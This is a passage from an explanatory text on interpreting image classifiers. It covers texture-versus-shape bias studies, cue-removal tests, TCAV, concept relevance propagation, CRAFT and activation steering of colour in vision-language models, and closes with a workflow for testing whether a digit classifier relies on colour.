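The best-known tests of this kind on photographs concern texture rather than colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture point to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. A ResNet-50 classified the cat image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

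The full set had 1,280 such images in 16 categories. The researchers made them from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly on their own. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The results count only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Answers that followed the shape |
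|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

A substantial share of the answers matched neither cue and so do not appear in these figures.

Geirhos and colleagues had also found that the networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, or silhouettes may just have looked unlike anything in their training data. The researchers designed the conflicting images to avoid this ambiguity.

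They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The share of its answers that followed the shape rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on the training images.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only the object. The texture images also contain colours and small pieces of outline. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

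Earlier evidence supports the complaint about the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) masked the backgrounds of the conflicting images in white, then gradually restored their texture. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of texture in the background.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced the texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed the colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories, and this time people chose from written class names.

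The table gives accuracy after each edit as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. CLIP learned from images paired with text.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
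| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training far more than reducing texture did. If the network had relied on texture alone, shuffling pieces of the image should have had little effect, since each piece keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

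But the edits differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Some of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5% may come from this difference. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Modern training methods may include similar distortions, which would make a network look less dependent on shape than it is. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits leave remnants of each cue and can introduce artefacts.

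The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a network gives 5 points to the class that matches an image's texture, 4 to the class that matches its shape, and at most 2 to any other class. When texture and shape conflict, the texture class wins by 5 to 4. If the texture is removed, the shape class still wins by 4 to 2. The network gives more weight to texture but can classify the image correctly without it. This difference explains part of the studies' disagreement. The rest is mostly about how much local shape the "texture" in the original images contained. Both studies suggest that the architecture doesn't force a network to give more weight to texture than to shape.

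Digits can be used for both kinds of test. A 3 in the usual colour of a 7 puts colour and shape in conflict, which tests whether a network will fail when the colours change. A grey 3 removes the colour cue, which tests whether the network can recognise the digit without it.

How much colour matters also depends on the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that networks lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs without colour. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks could classify almost nothing from colour alone. But removing colour lowered accuracy substantially on most of the medical datasets they tested, which included images of skin, blood cells and tissue. In those fields, even when a heatmap highlights the right spot, it is well worth testing whether the network relies on colour there.

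### Testing a concept inside the network

An intervention on the image establishes that colour matters but not how the network processes it. Several methods examine the activations for this purpose.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects example images of a concept, such as "red", and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the network. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.

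The method then calculates how the class score changes when the activations $a$ of an image $x$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S_C^c(x) = \nabla_a \, y^c(x) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of images of the class for which this change is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_C^c = \frac{\text{number of images of class } c \text{ with } S_C^c(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } c}$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for red ink and one for the stroke of a 3. With well-chosen examples, the vector for "red" is (1, 0). In a network that relies on colour, the gradient of the score for "3" might be (8, 0), so the sensitivity is 8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 8. In a network that relies on shape, the gradient is (0, 8) and the sensitivity is 0. TCAV can therefore tell apart two networks whose Grad-CAM maps are identical.

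Testing with concept activation vectors fails when the examples mix colour and shape. If all the examples of "red" are red 3s, the linear classifier can use shape as well as colour, and the vector becomes about (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is then 5.7 in both networks, so the shape network seems to depend on red. The examples should include red digits of every class, and the comparison set should contain digits of the same classes in other colours.

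Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used TCAV to find that red was important for "fire engine" in the networks they tested. Thirty images per concept were enough to find that arms mattered for "dumbbell". To check TCAV against a known answer, they trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each, and varied how often the word was correct. They then removed the words to see which networks depended on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result.

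Fifty people judged from pixel-level heatmaps whether the object or the word in an image mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, not Grad-CAM. Still, the word and the object were in different places, so this task should have been easier than separating a digit's colour from its shape.

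Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation, typically 500 times, with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the scores with those of vectors that separate one random set of images from another. The scores of these random vectors tend to lie near 0.5.

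A TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 8. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises this because it can make the score vary widely between runs. Each sensitivity also describes only a small step, with the same risk of saturation as in Grad-CAM. On Coloured MNIST, the comparison methods in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, which included TCAV, tended to overestimate how much colour mattered. A TCAV score is therefore better evidence that a network is sensitive to a concept than of how sensitive it is.

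### One heatmap for each channel

TCAV gives one number for a whole class and no location. Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used on the Northern Flicker, keeps the locations and separates the channels. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in proportion to what they contributed:

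$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$'s input, and $z_j$ is the total of these contributions. If two units contributed 6 and 2 to a unit with a relevance of 4, they receive relevances of 3 and 1.

To make a heatmap for one channel, the method sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, then passes the remaining relevance back towards the pixels. The red-ink channel and the stroke channel therefore get separate maps, and the map for a channel that the network doesn't use is blank. The method requires sample images from which a person can name each channel, but no labelled concepts.

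A channel's name can fit one class and mislead for another. In a VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found channels that responded to the letters of a watermark on photographs of safes. One of these, channel 361, also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, so "watermark" would be the wrong name for it in photographs of pumas. A concept can also spread over several channels, and then no single map shows it.

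They tested how much the watermark mattered by setting the 20 most relevant channels in its region to zero, one after another. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without these channels. The list of channels alone could not have shown this.

In a user study, people had to decide whether a thick black border around an image had influenced a classifier. When it had, they answered correctly in 89.1% of cases with concept relevance propagation and 74.9% with Grad-CAM. When it hadn't, they were correct in 72.6% and 52.6% of cases. Guessing would give 50% either way. The border occupies a separate part of the image, so the study shows that the extra maps help people, but not that they help when cues overlap. Participants also rated the concept relevance propagation explanations as the least clear of the five kinds in the study.

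### Finding concepts without naming them first

A concept can also be a combination of channels. *CRAFT* searches for such combinations in crops from images of one class. It arranges the activations in a table $B$, with one row per crop and one column per channel, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones without negative numbers:

$$B \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ describes a concept by how strongly it involves each channel, and $U$ contains the strength of each concept in each crop. The method splits concepts that are too broad into narrower ones and shows the crops in which each concept is strongest (*Sparks of Explainability*, 2025). It estimates a concept's importance with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying that concept's strength. It can also produce a heatmap for each concept.

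CRAFT needs neither labels nor a list of suspected cues, so it can find a concept nobody thought to test. But it can only separate cues that vary separately in the crops. Suppose the activations for red ink and stroke are (1, 1) in one crop and (0.5, 0.5) in another. A single concept with the channel pattern (1, 1) explains both crops perfectly, so CRAFT doesn't need to split it. Adding a green 3 with activations (0, 1) requires a second concept. If nearly every 3 in the collection is red, CRAFT is likely to return one concept, "red 3".

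The quality of CRAFT's rankings also varies between networks. Göller and colleagues removed the concepts that CRAFT ranked highest and measured the effect on the prediction. In ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the rankings became more faithful as the networks grew more accurate. In VGG-16, the rankings stayed comparatively poor throughout training.

### Changing a colour inside the model

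Changing an internal direction and watching the output is a stronger test than naming the direction. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this with three models that answer questions about images in words. To find a direction for each colour, they fed each model synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, averaged the activations for that colour, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to a length of 1.

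To turn red into blue, they took the part of each activation vector $h$ that lies along the red direction and moved it to the blue one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v_{\text{red}}) \, v_{\text{red}} + (h \cdot v_{\text{red}}) \, v_{\text{blue}}$$

If the three numbers in a vector stood for red, blue and roundness, (5, 0, 3) would become (0, 5, 3), with roundness unchanged.

In one example, the model Qwen described a photograph of a red rose as showing a blue one. Across 300 such colour changes on 60 photographs, Qwen reported the new colour in 84.7% of cases, InternVL in 88.4% and Gemma in 95.7%. The directions worked on real objects of many forms, although they came from plain synthetic shapes. Combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square", were also more alike when they shared a colour or a shape than when they shared neither, whichever colour or shape it was. Savietto and colleagues conclude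 that the models represent colour and shape largely independently.

Directions from trained classifiers did much worse, succeeding 3.7% of the time in both Qwen and Gemma. A classifier can separate the training examples along a direction that the model hardly uses. TCAV also gets its vectors from a linear classifier, so this result is a good reason to test a vector by changing the activations along it. The result doesn't refute TCAV, because the models and the classifier were different here.

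Swapping whole combinations of colour and shape was harder. Changing a red square into a blue triangle, for example, counted as a success only if the model's output included the new object, omitted the old one and left a third object unchanged. This worked in 78.1% of cases with Qwen but only 35.9% with InternVL.

Steering avoids the visible artefacts of an edited photograph, although it can create activations that no real image would produce. It also requires access to the model's internals and example images for every colour. Savietto and colleagues tested the models on naming colours, so their result shows that some models store colour separately from shape, but a digit classifier may not. To apply the method to the red 3, a user would swap the red direction for the green one inside the classifier and measure the score for "3".

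### An order of work

The heatmap comes first because it takes little compute and shows where to start editing the image. If it is bright on the digit and dark in the corners, the first edits should change the digit. Grad-CAM can mark the wrong place, so one edit should also change the background.

The next test is the intervention, which uses all four combinations of colour and shape, a control edit, and colours from the network's training data. Someone who only has to decide whether to trust the classifier on differently coloured digits can stop after this test.

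Repairing the network also requires the internal methods. Concept relevance propagation or CRAFT can suggest which channels carry the colour, and the user can check this by setting those channels to zero and repeating the four-image test. If the colour effect falls from 2.25 to nearly 0 while the shape effect stays at about 0.65, the channels carried the colour and little else. If both effects fall, the channels mix the two cues, and removing them would make the network worse at recognising a 3.
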